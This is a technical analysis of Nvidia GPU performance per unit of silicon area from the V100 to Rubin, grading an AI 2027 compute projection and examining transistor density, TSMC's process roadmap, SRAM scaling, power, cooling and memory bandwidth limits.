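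Disabled circuits explain some of the unevenness between the first two steps. Nvidia sells the V100 with 80 of its 84 SMs working, the A100 with 108 of 128 and the H100 with 132 of 144. HWCooling counts 124 SMs on each Rubin die in a diagram, which would mean 224 of 248 are working. The A100 had by far the largest share switched off, so part of the H100's apparent jump came from Nvidia using more of the die. If every SM had worked, growth would have been 1.45x a year from the V100 to the A100 and 1.59x a year from the A100 to the H100, instead of 1.39x and 1.65x.

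None of these corrections brings 16-bit growth since the H100 close to 1.35x a year. At that rate, performance per unit of area would grow about 3.3x in four years. Rubin would need a 16-bit peak of about 6,500 trillion operations per second to match that, even counting only the area of its compute dies.

### Grading the AI 2027 projection

The finished chip allows a direct comparison with Dean's projection of April 2025.

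| Rubin | Projected | Actual, compute dies only | Actual, with chiplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | 6,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Silicon area (H100 = 1) | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4–2.6 |
| 16-bit performance per area (H100 = 1) | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.6–1.7 |
| Performance density (H100 = 1) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5–3.7 |

Dean's projection for speed was 50 per cent too high. The error per unit of area is smaller if only the compute dies are counted, because they are also smaller than Dean expected. Performance per unit of area then rose 2.06x instead of the projected 2.5x, which is 1.27x a year over the three years Dean used, or 1.20x a year over the four years between shipping dates. If the chiplets are counted too, Dean was about right on area, and the projection for performance per unit of area was also about 50 per cent too high.

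Dean was right about the N3 process, and his date for mass production was only some months late. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) already described mass production as beginning on 1 April.

Measured in TPP, the forecast's own unit, the projection of 1.35x a year was too low. Rubin has 4.5 times the H100's performance density, which works out to 1.46x a year over four years. With the chiplets counted, it has between 3.5 and 3.7 times the density, or 1.36x to 1.39x a year, which is close to the projection.

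That would be too generous, because the 2.5x was an estimate of 16-bit performance. There was little reason to distinguish 16-bit speed from TPP at the time, since they had risen together on every chip in the series. Then Nvidia put most of Rubin's improvement into FP8 and FP4. As a result, TPP came out close to the forecast for reasons not anticipated in it, while 16-bit performance fell short.

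Which grade matters more depends on how developers use the chips. A developer who does everything in BF16 gets 2.06 times as much computation per square millimetre from Rubin as from the H100. One who does everything in FP8 gets 4.5 times as much. Suppose half of the operations run in FP8 and half in BF16 on both chips. The H100 then averages about 1,320 trillion operations per second and Rubin about 6,510 trillion:

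H100: 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 989 + 0.5 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 1,320

Rubin: 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 4,000 + 0.5 ÷ 17,500) ≈ 6,510

Rubin is 4.9 times as fast on 1.97 times the area, a gain of 2.5x per unit of area. Dean's projection for the compute dies is therefore almost exactly right for a developer with this mix, too high for one who uses less FP8, and too low for one who uses more.

Dean forecast that the average chip of 2027 would have 2.4 times the H100's performance density. Rubin is well above that, so whether the average reaches 2.4 depends on Rubin's share of production. The B300 of 2025 has a TPP of 56,000, based on the FP4 peak of 14,000 trillion operations per second that Del Sozzo and colleagues report. If its dies also total 1,600 square millimetres, its density is 1.8 times the H100's. A mix of Rubin and B300 chips would average 2.4 if Rubin made up about 22 per cent of the silicon. With B200s in place of B300s,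 Rubin's share would have to be about 35 per cent. These are modest shares for a chip in its first full year of production, so the 2027 average looks achievable when performance is measured in TPP.

This average also includes chips from other companies, whose performance per unit of area is harder to establish. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD's MI355X was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's B300 in 16-bit operations in 2025, but they compare whole packages. The AMD chip would outperform the B300 per square millimetre only if its logic dies totalled less than about 1,800 square millimetres.

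## How much more transistors can shrink

Most of the growth since the V100 has come from packing more transistors into each square millimetre. Splitting performance per unit of area into two factors shows how much:

operations per second per mm² = transistors per mm² × operations per second per transistor

The first factor depends mainly on the manufacturing process and the second mainly on chip design. The table uses transistor counts from Wccftech for the first four GPUs and from NVIDIA for Rubin, along with the compute-die areas and peak dense 16-bit performance given earlier.

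| GPU | Transistors (billion) | Million transistors per mm² | 16-bit operations per second per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 21.1 | 26 | 5,900 |
| A100 | 54.2 | 66 | 5,800 |
| H100 | 80 | 98 | 12,400 |
| B200 | 208 | 130 | 12,000 |
| Rubin | 336 | 210 | 11,900 |

From the V100 to Rubin, transistor density rose 8.1-fold, or 1.26x a year, and operations per transistor doubled, or 1.08x a year. Multiplying the two annual rates gives the 1.36x a year found for performance per unit of area.

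The doubling in operations per transistor happened entirely between the A100 and the H100, when wider tensor cores and a faster clock helped raise 16-bit performance 3.2-fold with only 1.5 times as many transistors. Operations per transistor fell slightly in each of the other steps.

16-bit performance per transistor has stayed flat since the H100 only because the clock got faster. Rubin's clock is about 1.19 times as fast as the H100's, so Rubin performs about a fifth fewer 16-bit operations per transistor in each cycle. Nvidia used many of the new transistors for shorter number formats. In FP8, operations per transistor rose 2.1-fold from the H100 to Rubin, or 1.20x a year.

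Rubin's density is less certain than the other figures. NVIDIA gives 336 billion transistors for the "full chip", which may include the two input-output chiplets. If it does, dividing by the estimated area of all the silicon gives 160 to 175 million transistors per square millimetre, and density has grown 1.22x to 1.23x a year since the V100.

### Moving input and output off the main dies

The chiplets also help explain why Rubin's compute dies are so much denser than the B200's. The circuits Nvidia moved to the chiplets have to drive signals through wires outside the chip, so they shrink much less than logic when the process improves.

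If they would have taken up 20 per cent of the main dies, moving them out leaves room for 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much computing circuitry. At 30 per cent, the upper end of the estimate by Patel and colleagues, the figure is 1.43. Rubin has 1.4 times as many SMs as the B200, so the move may account for much of the increase. The new process was still necessary, because Rubin's SMs are also more complex. Counting all the transistors, Rubin has 1.5 billion per SM, compared with 1.3 billion on the B200.

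A gain of 1.25x to 1.43x over the four years since the H100 works out to 1.06x to 1.09x a year. Without it, 16-bit performance per square millimetre of compute die would have grown by 1.09x to 1.13x a year instead of 1.20x.

Nvidia can't do this again with the same circuits. It could perhaps move the circuits that connect to the memory stacks, which Patel and colleagues don't include among those relocated, or more of the cache to another die. Each move would also work only once, and would hardly reduce the total silicon in the package.

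### How a new process raises density

The traditional method is to print everything smaller. LaPedus (2025), in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, says the industry usually aims to shrink selected features to 0.7 times their previous size with each generation. If a circuit's length and width both shrink that much, its area falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its previous value, and density roughly doubles. Chipmakers used to introduce a new process every 18 to 24 months and now take 24 to 36.

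When features stopped shrinking that quickly, engineers found other ways to save space. In the transistors that TSMC used up to its N3 generation, current flows through thin vertical fins, and the gate (the part that switches the current) wraps around three sides of each fin. Designers combine these transistors into standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logic function. In a post for the chip-analysis company TechInsights, *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?*, Fukuzaki finds that removing fins made the cells shorter and compensated for slower progress elsewhere. But a transistor needs at least one fin, which limits how far this method can go.

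With N2, TSMC has replaced the fins with nanosheets, which are stacked flat strips of silicon. The gate surrounds each sheet, so it controls the current better and reduces leakage. Designers can also choose the width of a sheet, whereas with fins they could only add or remove whole ones. Nanosheets have improved speed and power more than density.

TSMC's A16 process moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer and connects it directly to the transistors. On most chips, power and signal wires share the limited space in the layers above the transistors. Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC uncorks A16 with Super Power Rail* reports that A16's method saves more area than the two other ways of delivering power from the back. TSMC says A16 raises the density of a typical chip by 1.07x to 1.10x over N2P, the improved version of N2.

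### Why on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking

These methods have done much less for static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory that chips use for caches and registers. An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four form a loop that holds the bit, and two connect the loop to the wires for reading and writing.

The two halves of the memory cell's loop have to match closely. As transistors approach the size of a few atoms, small manufacturing differences become large relative to the transistor, and the halves no longer match well enough. Logic doesn't have this problem because every stage restores the signal to a clean zero or one, as *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains. The cell also needs to be easy to overwrite but hard to disturb while a circuit is reading it. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher*, a product manager at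 Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, blames the scaling problem on the difficulty of balancing these two requirements. Removing fins can't shrink the densest cells further, because they already have only one per transistor.

TSMC's densest SRAM cell measured 0.021 square micrometres on N5, which entered production in 2020. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reports that it was the same size on N3E, the version of N3 that most customers use, and only 5 per cent smaller on the original N3. According to TSMC's *Memory*, it is still 0.021 square micrometres on N2. Intel's densest cell on its competing 18A process is the same size.

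N2 nevertheless fits 1.1 times as much SRAM into the same area as the previous process. According to LaPedus, nanosheets leak less, so TSMC could attach 512 cells to each read-write wire instead of 256, and the array needs less supporting circuitry. Reducing this circuitry further offers limited gains. Cells of 0.021 square micrometres with nothing between them would store about 48 million bits per square millimetre, and N2 already reaches 38.1 million, so eliminating all the supporting circuitry would multiply density by at most another 1.25.

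Lammers, writing in Semiconductor Digest, gives 32 million bits per square millimetre for the N5 generation. SRAM density therefore grew 1.19x from N5 to N2 over five and a half years, or about 1.03x a year.

WikiChip Fuse shows the effect on a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40 per cent of them in SRAM. SRAM would take up 17.6 per cent of the chip's area on TSMC's 16-nanometre process, 22.5 per cent on N5 and nearly 30 per cent on N3. The whole chip would shrink from 56 square millimetres on N5 to 44 on N3, a density gain of only 1.27x.

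TSMC often quotes density for a mix of 50 per cent logic, 30 per cent SRAM and 20 per cent analog circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). If the SRAM and analog circuits stayed the same size, shrinking the logic could at most double the density of a chip with this mix, because the other circuits take up half its area.

Nvidia's GPUs are probably less exposed than this mix suggests. The H100's largest block of SRAM is its 50-megabyte level-2 cache. At 32 million bits per square millimetre, the cache would take up about 13 of the chip's 814 square millimetres. Fast caches need more space than the densest arrays, and the SMs have their own registers and local memories, but these would have to add a lot of area for SRAM to reach 30 per cent of the chip. Chips that keep a model's weights in SRAM, such as the Groq 3, are much more exposed.

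### TSMC's roadmap

The next table lists TSMC's claims for its recent and planned processes. A customer can take the speed gain or the power saving, but not both in full.

| Process | Compared with | Speed at same power | Power saved at same speed | Logic density | Density of mixed chip | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3E | N5 | 18–20% | over 30% | 1.6x | 1.3x | Late 2023 |
| N3P | N3E | 5% | 5–10% | – | 1.04x | Late 2024 |
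| N2 | N3E | 15% | 30% | 1.2x | 1.15x | Late 2025 |
| N2P | N3E | 18% | 36% | 1.2x | 1.15x | 2026 |
| A16 | N2P | 8–10% | 15–20% | – | 1.07x–1.10x | 2027 |
| A14 | N2 | 10–15% | 25–30% | 1.23x | 1.2x | 2028 |
| N2U | N2P | 3–4% | 8–10% | 1.02x–1.03x | – | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | – | – | 1.06x | – | 2029 |
| A12 | A16 | – | – | – | – | 2029 |

The density claims for N2P come from TSMC, and N2 has the same figures because the two share design rules. The N3 dates and the mixed densities for N3E and N3P come from *TSMC's 3nm update* (Tom's Hardware, 2025). *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (TechNode, 2026) puts the start of N2 production in the fourth quarter of 2025.

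TSMC (2026) announced A13, A12 and N2U in April. A13 is A14 printed about 3 per cent smaller in each direction, which saves 6 per cent of the area. A12 combines A14's transistors with backside power, and TSMC hasn't published density figures for it.

TSMC had planned A16 for 2026. Kevin Zhang, its deputy co-chief operating officer, told reporters that the process would be ready that year but that volume production depended on customers and would probably start in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC's roadmap is now split between small yearly improvements for phones and larger ones every two years for AI and other high-performance chips. A16 and A12 belong to the second group.

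These claims imply the following yearly growth, assuming A14 starts in mid-2028. The first row uses the 1.8x logic gain from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech*.

| Step | Years | Logic density per year | Mixed density per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 2 | 1.34x | – |
| N5 to N3E | 3.5 | 1.14x | 1.08x |
| N3E to N2 | 2 | 1.10x | 1.07x |
| N2 to A14 | 2.6 | 1.08x | 1.07x |

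The middle rows depend on which version of N3 is used. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* lists a logic density gain of 1.7x for the original N3, which entered production in late 2022. With that version, growth is 1.23x a year from N5 to N3, but only 1.04x from N3 to N2. Growth from N5 to N2 is 1.13x a year with either version.

N2's density gain also looks larger because TSMC compares it with N3E. Nvidia's Rubin uses an N3P-type process, which is already 1.04 times as dense as N3E, so the mixed gain from there to N2P is about 1.11x. Adding A16's backside power raises the gain to between 1.18x and 1.22x. If Nvidia's planned 2028 GPU generation used A16, its density would have grown by about 1.09x or 1.10x a year since Rubin.

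The transistor density of GPUs doesn't have to match TSMC's claims for logic exactly, but over the long run it has stayed close to them. TSMC claims density gains of 3x from 16 nanometres to N7, 1.8x from N7 to N5, and 1.6x from N5 to N3E. Together these multiply to 8.6x, close to the 8.1x increase in the density of Nvidia's GPUs from the V100 to Rubin.

Since the H100, however, Nvidia has increased transistor density more than the process alone would suggest. The B200 was 1.32 times as dense as the H100 on nearly the same process. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* cites a TechInsights estimate of 313 million transistors per square millimetre for N2's densest logic. Working backwards from that estimate using TSMC's claimed density gains gives about 260 million for N3E and 163 million for N5. The H100 reaches about 60 per cent of the density its class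 of process allows, while the B200 and Rubin each reach about 80 per cent.

This comparison is rough because the estimate depends on the mix of cells. But it suggests that part of the recent growth came from using the process more fully, and that Nvidia can gain at most another 1.25x that way. Growth of 1.10x a year until 2029 is therefore a reasonable estimate, though perhaps slightly generous. It is also at the bottom of the 1.1x to 1.2x range that Dean expected for the longer term.

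### Reasons to expect more after 2029

TSMC still has options it hasn't used. None of the processes it has announced up to 2029 needs High-NA lithography, which uses newer, very expensive machines to print finer features. Intel plans to start using these machines in 2027 or 2028. Zhang said that TSMC might need them one day, but that its engineers kept finding ways to shrink transistors without them.

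SRAM may start shrinking again too. TSMC expects its A14 process to increase the density of mixed chips by about 20 per cent, almost as much as it increases logic density. With TSMC's standard mix, SRAM would have to become at least 1.13 times as dense to achieve this, even if analog circuits shrank as much as logic. But TSMC's figures are rounded targets for a process two years away, and Semiconductor Engineering notes that published SRAM improvements have often been larger than the eventual results.

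Researchers have proposed more ambitious SRAM designs. In 2021 imec, a Belgian research institute that works with most large chipmakers, presented a design with about 60 million bits per square millimetre, according to WikiChip Fuse. It would need a process more advanced than 2 nanometres, with wiring on both sides of the transistors. *A Process-Aware Hybrid Si/IGO Monolithic-3D 6T SRAM with BEOL Pass-Gates* (2026) proposes moving two of each cell's six transistors into the wiring layers above the others. In simulations, the cell is 25 per cent smaller than a high-performance 2-nanometre cell but uses more power on standby.

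Imec's SRAM density would be nearly 1.6 times N2's. If it reached production in 2032, SRAM density would have grown by about 1.07x a year since N2, clearly faster than it has recently but still slower than logic density.

The main candidate for shrinking logic further is the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET). Chips use two complementary types of transistor, which normally sit side by side, and a CFET stacks one on top of the other. IRDS (2022), an industry roadmap, includes this stacking among the ways to keep shrinking standard cells. Chip Scale Review (2020) presents it as the way to reduce cell height from five wiring tracks to three. If cell width stayed the same, that would make logic 1.67 times as dense.

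Such a gain would be as large as the one from N5 to N3E. Spread over six years, it would add 1.09x a year, which would continue the current pace. Returning to the old rate of 1.25x a year would require a 3.8-fold increase over the same six years. CFETs, High-NA lithography and ordinary shrinking together might deliver more than any one of them alone, but TSMC's published roadmap doesn't yet show a return to the old rate.

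The industry therefore has a good argument against progress stopping completely around 2030, which was likely under Epoch AI's 2022 model, but a much weaker argument for continued growth of 1.35x a year.

### What operations per transistor would have to add

If density grows more slowly, each transistor has to do more work to keep performance per unit of area growing by 1.35x a year. With density growing at 1.10x:

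1.35 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.23

| Density growth per year | Growth in operations per transistor needed for 1.35x | Performance growth if operations per transistor grow 1.08x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26x | 1.07x | 1.36x |
| 1.15x | 1.17x | 1.24x |
| 1.10x | 1.23x | 1.19x |
| 1.07x | 1.26x | 1.16x |

Nvidia's 16-bit operations per transistor have grown by an average of 1.08x a year since the V100 and have not grown since the H100. To grow by 1.23x a year, operations per transistor would have to rise about 2.3-fold every four years, slightly more than the 2.15-fold increase from the A100 to the H100, the only large increase in the series. A GPU on A16 in 2028 would need about 1.5 times as many 16-bit operations per transistor as Rubin.

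One way to get more operations per transistor is to use larger tensor cores, which reuse data more and need less control circuitry for each multiplication. Patel and colleagues believe that Nvidia went from 32-by-32 grids of multipliers on the H100 to 64-by-64 on Blackwell, and that it could go to 128-by-128. Google already uses 256-by-256 grids. But larger grids are harder to program, and a single defect can disable more of the chip. They also haven't raised overall 16-bit operations per transistor so far, since the B200 performs slightly fewer than the H100.

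FP8 comes much closer to sustaining 1.35x a year. FP8 operations per transistor have grown by 1.20x a year since the H100, which, combined with density growth of 1.10x, would give 1.32x. In each chip's fastest format, operations per transistor grew by 1.37x a year from the V100 to Rubin, more than enough to make up for slower growth in density. Continuing at that pace would require either formats shorter than FP4 or new design improvements as large as the earlier ones.

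Faster transistors will provide some of the required growth, because a higher clock speed raises operations per transistor. TSMC's claimed speed gains from N3E to A14 multiply to 1.27x to 1.32x, or about 1.05x to 1.06x a year. If Nvidia used the whole gain for higher clock speeds, design would still have to add about 1.17x a year. Power per square millimetre would also rise in step with density, because TSMC states its speed gains at constant power per circuit and more circuits would fit in the same area.

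## Limits from power, memory and chip stacking

More transistors are useful only if the chip can power them, remove their heat and supply them with data. The effect of power on performance per unit of area follows from an identity:

operations per second per mm² = operations per joule × watts per mm²

Performance per square millimetre, in operations per second, equals operations per joule multiplied by watts per square millimetre, because a watt is one joule per second. It can therefore grow only if each operation uses less energy or each square millimetre of silicon uses more power.

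### Watts per square millimetre

Rubin's power rating is less clear than its speed. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet doesn't list power, although its footnotes assume 1,800 watts per GPU. Chu and colleagues put the maximum at 2,300 watts and describe 1,800 watts as the more efficient of two default settings. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, Nvidia first announced 1,800 watts and then raised the limit to stay ahead of AMD, but this comes from an unofficial source.

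Blackwell's power rating also varies by version. Andy Sun's online comparison of Nvidia systems lists 1,000 watts for the ordinary B200 and up to 1,200 watts for the version in GB200 systems. The table uses 1,200 watts because the peak of 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second is for the GB200 version.

| GPU | Rated power (watts) | Watts per mm² | 16-bit operations per joule (trillion) | FP8 operations per joule (trillion) |
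|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 300 | 0.37 | 0.42 | – |
| A100 | 400 | 0.48 | 0.78 | – |
| H100 | 700 | 0.86 | 1.41 | 2.8 |
| B200 (in GB200) | 1,200 | 0.75 | 2.08 | 4.2 |
| Rubin, efficient setting | 1,800 | 1.13 | up to 2.22 | up to 9.7 |
| Rubin, maximum | 2,300 | 1.44 | 1.74 | 7.6 |

From the V100 to Rubin at its maximum setting, watts per square millimetre rose 3.9-fold and 16-bit operations per joule rose 4.2-fold, which together produced the 16-fold gain in performance per unit of area. Power density grew 1.16x a year and efficiency grew 1.17x, so about half of the 1.36x annual growth came from putting more power through the same area. If Rubin could reach its full peak performance at 1,800 watts, the yearly rates would be 1.13x for power density and 1.20x for efficiency.

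This differs from earlier GPUs, for which Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues found roughly constant power per square millimetre across most process sizes. Much of the increase comes from the H100, which used 1.8 times as many watts per square millimetre as the A100. That explains about half of the H100's unusually large gain.

The step from the B200 to Rubin is more worrying for 16-bit performance. Power per unit of area nearly doubled at the maximum setting, while performance per unit of area rose only 1.6x, so Rubin does fewer 16-bit operations per joule than the B200. In FP8, it does 1.8 times as many per joule as the B200. The 16-bit comparison may be slightly unfair to Rubin, because its 2,300-watt rating has to cover the chip's most demanding work, and 16-bit calculations may draw less.

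The power ratings also include the memory stacks, so every GPU's processor dies draw somewhat less power per square millimetre than the table shows. Counting the area of Rubin's input-output chiplets would reduce its maximum to between 1.1 and 1.2 watts per square millimetre.

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that efficiency grew much faster, with 16-bit operations per watt rising 1.55x a year among Nvidia's top GPUs from 2007 to 2025. But their series starts before tensor cores were introduced, so it includes the jump in efficiency that tensor cores brought. They also find that the power rating of the top GPUs grew 1.09x a year, from 171 watts to 1,100.

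### Why smaller transistors no longer save enough power

Most of the power in a busy chip goes into charging and discharging transistors and wires. For each transistor, this power is roughly proportional to:

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Suppose a new process shrinks every dimension to 0.7 times its old size. Capacitance, the charge a circuit stores per volt, also falls to about 0.7 times its old value. If the voltage falls to 0.7 as well and the clock becomes 1.43 times as fast, each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 ≈ 0.49 times as much power. It also takes up 0.49 times as much area, so watts per square millimetre stay the same even though a chip of the same size has twice as many transistors and runs them faster.

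This relationship is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, and it broke down in the mid-2000s because voltages stopped falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, and if designers lower the supply voltage, they have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But lowering the threshold makes the transistor leak more current when it is off. Leakage rises about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts taken off the threshold, so it soon cancels the power saved by the lower supply voltage.

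At a constant voltage and clock speed, the same shrink cuts power per transistor only to 0.7 times its previous value. With about twice as many transistors in the same area, power per square millimetre rises by a factor of 0.7 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 1.43. Chu and colleagues report that Rubin's supply voltage is about 1 volt, not much lower than that of processors 20 years ago.

Chipmakers still reduce energy use in other ways, such as better control of leakage. TSMC's claimed power savings from N3E to A14 would increase operations per joule by about 1.15x to 1.17x a year at the same speed. If watts per square millimetre stopped rising, chip design would have to improve efficiency by a further 1.16x or so a year to keep performance per unit of area growing at 1.35x a year.

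Nvidia could instead keep raising the power. If power kept growing at its average pace since the V100, two dies the size of Rubin's would need about 4,200 watts in four years, or 4,200 amperes at 1 volt. Large currents waste energy because the loss in a conductor grows with the square of the current. Rubin's board, which holds two GPUs and a CPU, draws about 4,800 watts. Chu and colleagues note that Nvidia now brings power onto the board at 50 volts instead of 12, which cuts the current from 400 amperes to 96 and the loss by a factor of 17. The last conversion to 1 volt still has to happen close to the chip.

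Raising the clock speed is an inefficient way to use more power. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and if the two rise in proportion, power grows with the cube of the clock speed. A 10 per cent faster clock then takes 33 per cent more power. Chu and colleagues write that Rubin's maximum setting increases the power use of a whole rack by 20 per cent but increases performance by much less. Some operators already run their GPUs below the maximum for this reason.

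Nvidia's two default settings reflect the same trade-off, with MaxP giving the highest GPU power and MaxQ the best application performance per watt. In *Maximizing AI Factory Performance per Watt*, Nvidia goes further and cuts the power set aside for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs from 136 to 101 kilowatts, with no change in throughput on the language model DeepSeek-R1. Its software does this by tuning each GPU and moving unused power between racks. The lower power budget is 1,400 watts per GPU, including its share of the rack's CPUs and network chips, or less than 0.9 watts per square millimetre. The silicon therefore did this work at about the H100's rated power density, although a rack could still borrow power from its neighbours for short peaks.

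### Getting the heat out

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. The amount a cooling system can remove depends on the temperature difference between the transistors and the coolant, and on how strongly the materials in between resist the flow of heat:

temperature difference = watts per mm² × thermal resistance

Heat travels from the transistors through the silicon, a thin layer of filler, a metal lid, a second layer of filler and a metal cold plate before it reaches the liquid coolant. Each layer slows the flow of heat.

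Nvidia's Rubin generation of racks is the first with 100 per cent liquid cooling and no fans, according to Parker (2026) in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, a post on Nvidia's blog. In the previous generation, air removed 15 per cent of the heat from each compute tray, according to Chu and colleagues. Business Today's *NVIDIA says its new liquid cooling system can reduce water and energy* reports that the coolant, three parts water to one part propylene glycol, enters at 45°C and leaves at about 55°C.

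If the coolant warms by 10 degrees, about 3.5 litres a minute can carry away 2,300 watts. Removing the same heat with air that warms by 10 degrees would take about 12,000 litres a minute. Liquid cooling therefore removes one obstacle to higher power, but the heat still has to get from the transistors to the liquid.

If the transistors are allowed to reach 95°C and the coolant averages 50°C, the difference is 45 degrees. At Rubin's maximum of 1.44 watts per square millimetre, that allows a temperature rise of at most 31 degrees for each watt per square millimetre, compared with 52 degrees at the H100's power density. If the die is three-quarters of a millimetre thick, the silicon alone accounts for about six degrees per watt per square millimetre, which no cold plate can change.

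Nvidia reduced the thermal resistance of the other layers for Rubin. Chu and colleagues describe a liquid metal between the lid and the cold plate, with gold plating to stop it corroding the surfaces. The channels in the cold plate are now 100 micrometres apart instead of 150, which gives the coolant more contact area. These calculations use averages, but tensor cores produce more heat than most of the chip, and heat spreads only a short distance sideways through the silicon. The hottest spots may therefore limit the clock speed before the average does.

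Nvidia could remove more heat from its chips by using colder coolant. With coolant averaging 20°C, the temperature difference in the example would be 75 degrees instead of 45, and the same materials could carry 1.7 times as much heat. But Nvidia has chosen warm coolant, which lets many data centres release heat into the outside air for most of the year without running chillers. The cost of electricity and cooling therefore seems likely to limit the power of these chips before the physics of heat flow does.

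### When data arrive too slowly

A chip can run at its peak only if numbers reach its circuits fast enough. Otherwise the circuits wait, and adding more of them doesn't help. A simple model gives the highest speed a program can reach:

speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

Operations per byte measures how often the chip reuses each piece of data. Dividing peak speed by memory bandwidth gives the amount of reuse a program needs to keep all the arithmetic circuits busy.

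| GPU | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 16-bit operations per byte | FP8 operations per byte | FP4 operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.3 | 300 | 600 | – |
| B200 (in GB200) | 8 | 313 | 625 | 1,250 |
| Rubin | 22 | 182 | 795 | 1,591 |

From Blackwell to Rubin, memory bandwidth rose by about 2.8x, while peak computing speed rose by 1.6x for 16-bit numbers and 3.5x for FP8 and FP4. Programs that use 16-bit numbers can therefore reach peak speed more easily, but those that use the shorter formats must reuse data loaded from memory about 1.27 times as much to do so.

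Training usually reuses data many times. Multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers in FP8 takes about 2,700 operations for each byte that the chip must read or write, well above the 795 that Rubin needs. Generating text for one user with 4-bit weights takes only four operations per byte, because each byte holds two weights and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. At 22 terabytes per second, Rubin could then do 88 trillion operations per second, or 0.25 per cent of its FP4 peak.

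Operators get more from the chip by serving many users at once, because the chip can use each weight it reads for all of them. With 100 users, Rubin could reach 8,800 trillion operations per second and the B200 could reach 3,200 trillion. Rubin would be 2.75 times as fast, which equals its advantage in memory bandwidth, and the rest of its 3.5x gain in peak speed would go unused. Rubin would need about 400 users to reach its peak speed. These estimates are optimistic because the chip must also read the stored context of each conversation, which users don't share.

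For a long time, memory bandwidth grew more slowly than arithmetic performance, a widening gap known as the memory wall. Epoch AI found in 2023 that bandwidth on AI chips doubled only about every four years, much more slowly than FP32 performance. Among the top Nvidia GPUs in the study by Del Sozzo and colleagues, bandwidth grew 1.30x a year, while 16-bit performance grew 1.69x.

Memory bandwidth per square millimetre of processor die grew 3.4-fold in the four years after the H100, or 1.36x a year. That is faster than 16-bit performance per unit of area (1.20x) and slower than FP8 (1.46x). For an operator whose chips spend most of their time generating text, bandwidth is probably the best guide to useful growth, and its growth rate matches the one in Dean's forecast.

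Repeating that increase may be difficult. Nvidia attributes it partly to HBM4, a new generation of memory whose interface is twice as wide. Nvidia also asked its suppliers to run the memory faster than the industry standard, and Chu and colleagues expected the first Rubin GPUs to reach about 20 terabytes per second instead of 22. The memory stacks sit beside the processor, so their connections cross the edges of the dies. Shrinking transistors adds computing power throughout a die without lengthening its edges.

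Larger on-chip memories can reduce how much data crosses the chip's edges. Ibarra and colleagues report that each of Rubin's streaming multiprocessors can use 328 kibibytes of shared memory, up from 228 on Blackwell. But this memory takes up area that arithmetic circuits could use, and its cells have almost stopped shrinking with new manufacturing processes.

### Measured speed

Early tests suggest that Rubin's real gains are large. Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin results that the cloud company CoreWeave published in July 2026 with their own tests of Blackwell systems, using output tokens per second per megawatt of power. The ratio depends on how quickly the system answers each user.

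| Tokens per second for each user | Rubin compared with GB300 (July 2026) | Rubin compared with GB200 (2025 software) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Nearly 2x | Under 3x at the lowest speeds |
| 150 | Between 2x and 4x | About 10x |
| 200 | About 4x | About 6x |
| 300 | 5.4x | – |

The comparison with GB300, the updated Blackwell system, is fairer because both sets of results are from the same month. Nvidia's advertised tenfold gain comes from a comparison with year-old software. The 5.4x gain at 300 tokens per second is also a poor summary, since GB300 can barely reach that speed and serves very few users at once when it does.

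CoreWeave ran DeepSeek-R1, an older model with 671 billion parameters, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. It used FP4 and the usual techniques for fast serving, such as predicting several tokens ahead and checking them together. Each test was a single question and answer, so the results don't cover the long, many-step tasks of AI agents, where Rubin's larger bandwidth might help more.

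The results have other weaknesses. CoreWeave used a pre-production rack from Dell, and Ibarra and colleagues had not verified its data. The power figures are estimates of how much power a data centre would set aside for each system, not measurements of how much the system used. Rubin's software was also new, so its results will probably improve.

Throughput per megawatt is not the same as throughput per square millimetre, but the cost estimates by Ibarra and colleagues make a rough conversion possible. They estimate that a Rubin GPU costs its owner $3.57 an hour, compared with $1.84 for a GPU in a GB200 system. At up to 100 tokens per second for each user, tokens from Rubin are still about 1.5 times cheaper. Each GPU must therefore produce about 2.9 times as many:

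1.5 × (3.57 ÷ 1.84) ≈ 2.9

Both GPUs have about 1,600 square millimetres of processor dies, so this is also the gain per unit of area. It is close to the 2.75x gain in bandwidth and below the 3.5x gain in peak FP4 speed, as the memory model would predict. At 200 to 250 tokens per second, where Rubin's tokens are about three times cheaper, the gain is 5.8x, which is more than either bandwidth or peak FP4 speed can explain. Faster communication between GPUs is a likely reason. Rubin's links have twice the bandwidth and less delay, and delays matter most when each user gets a fast answer.

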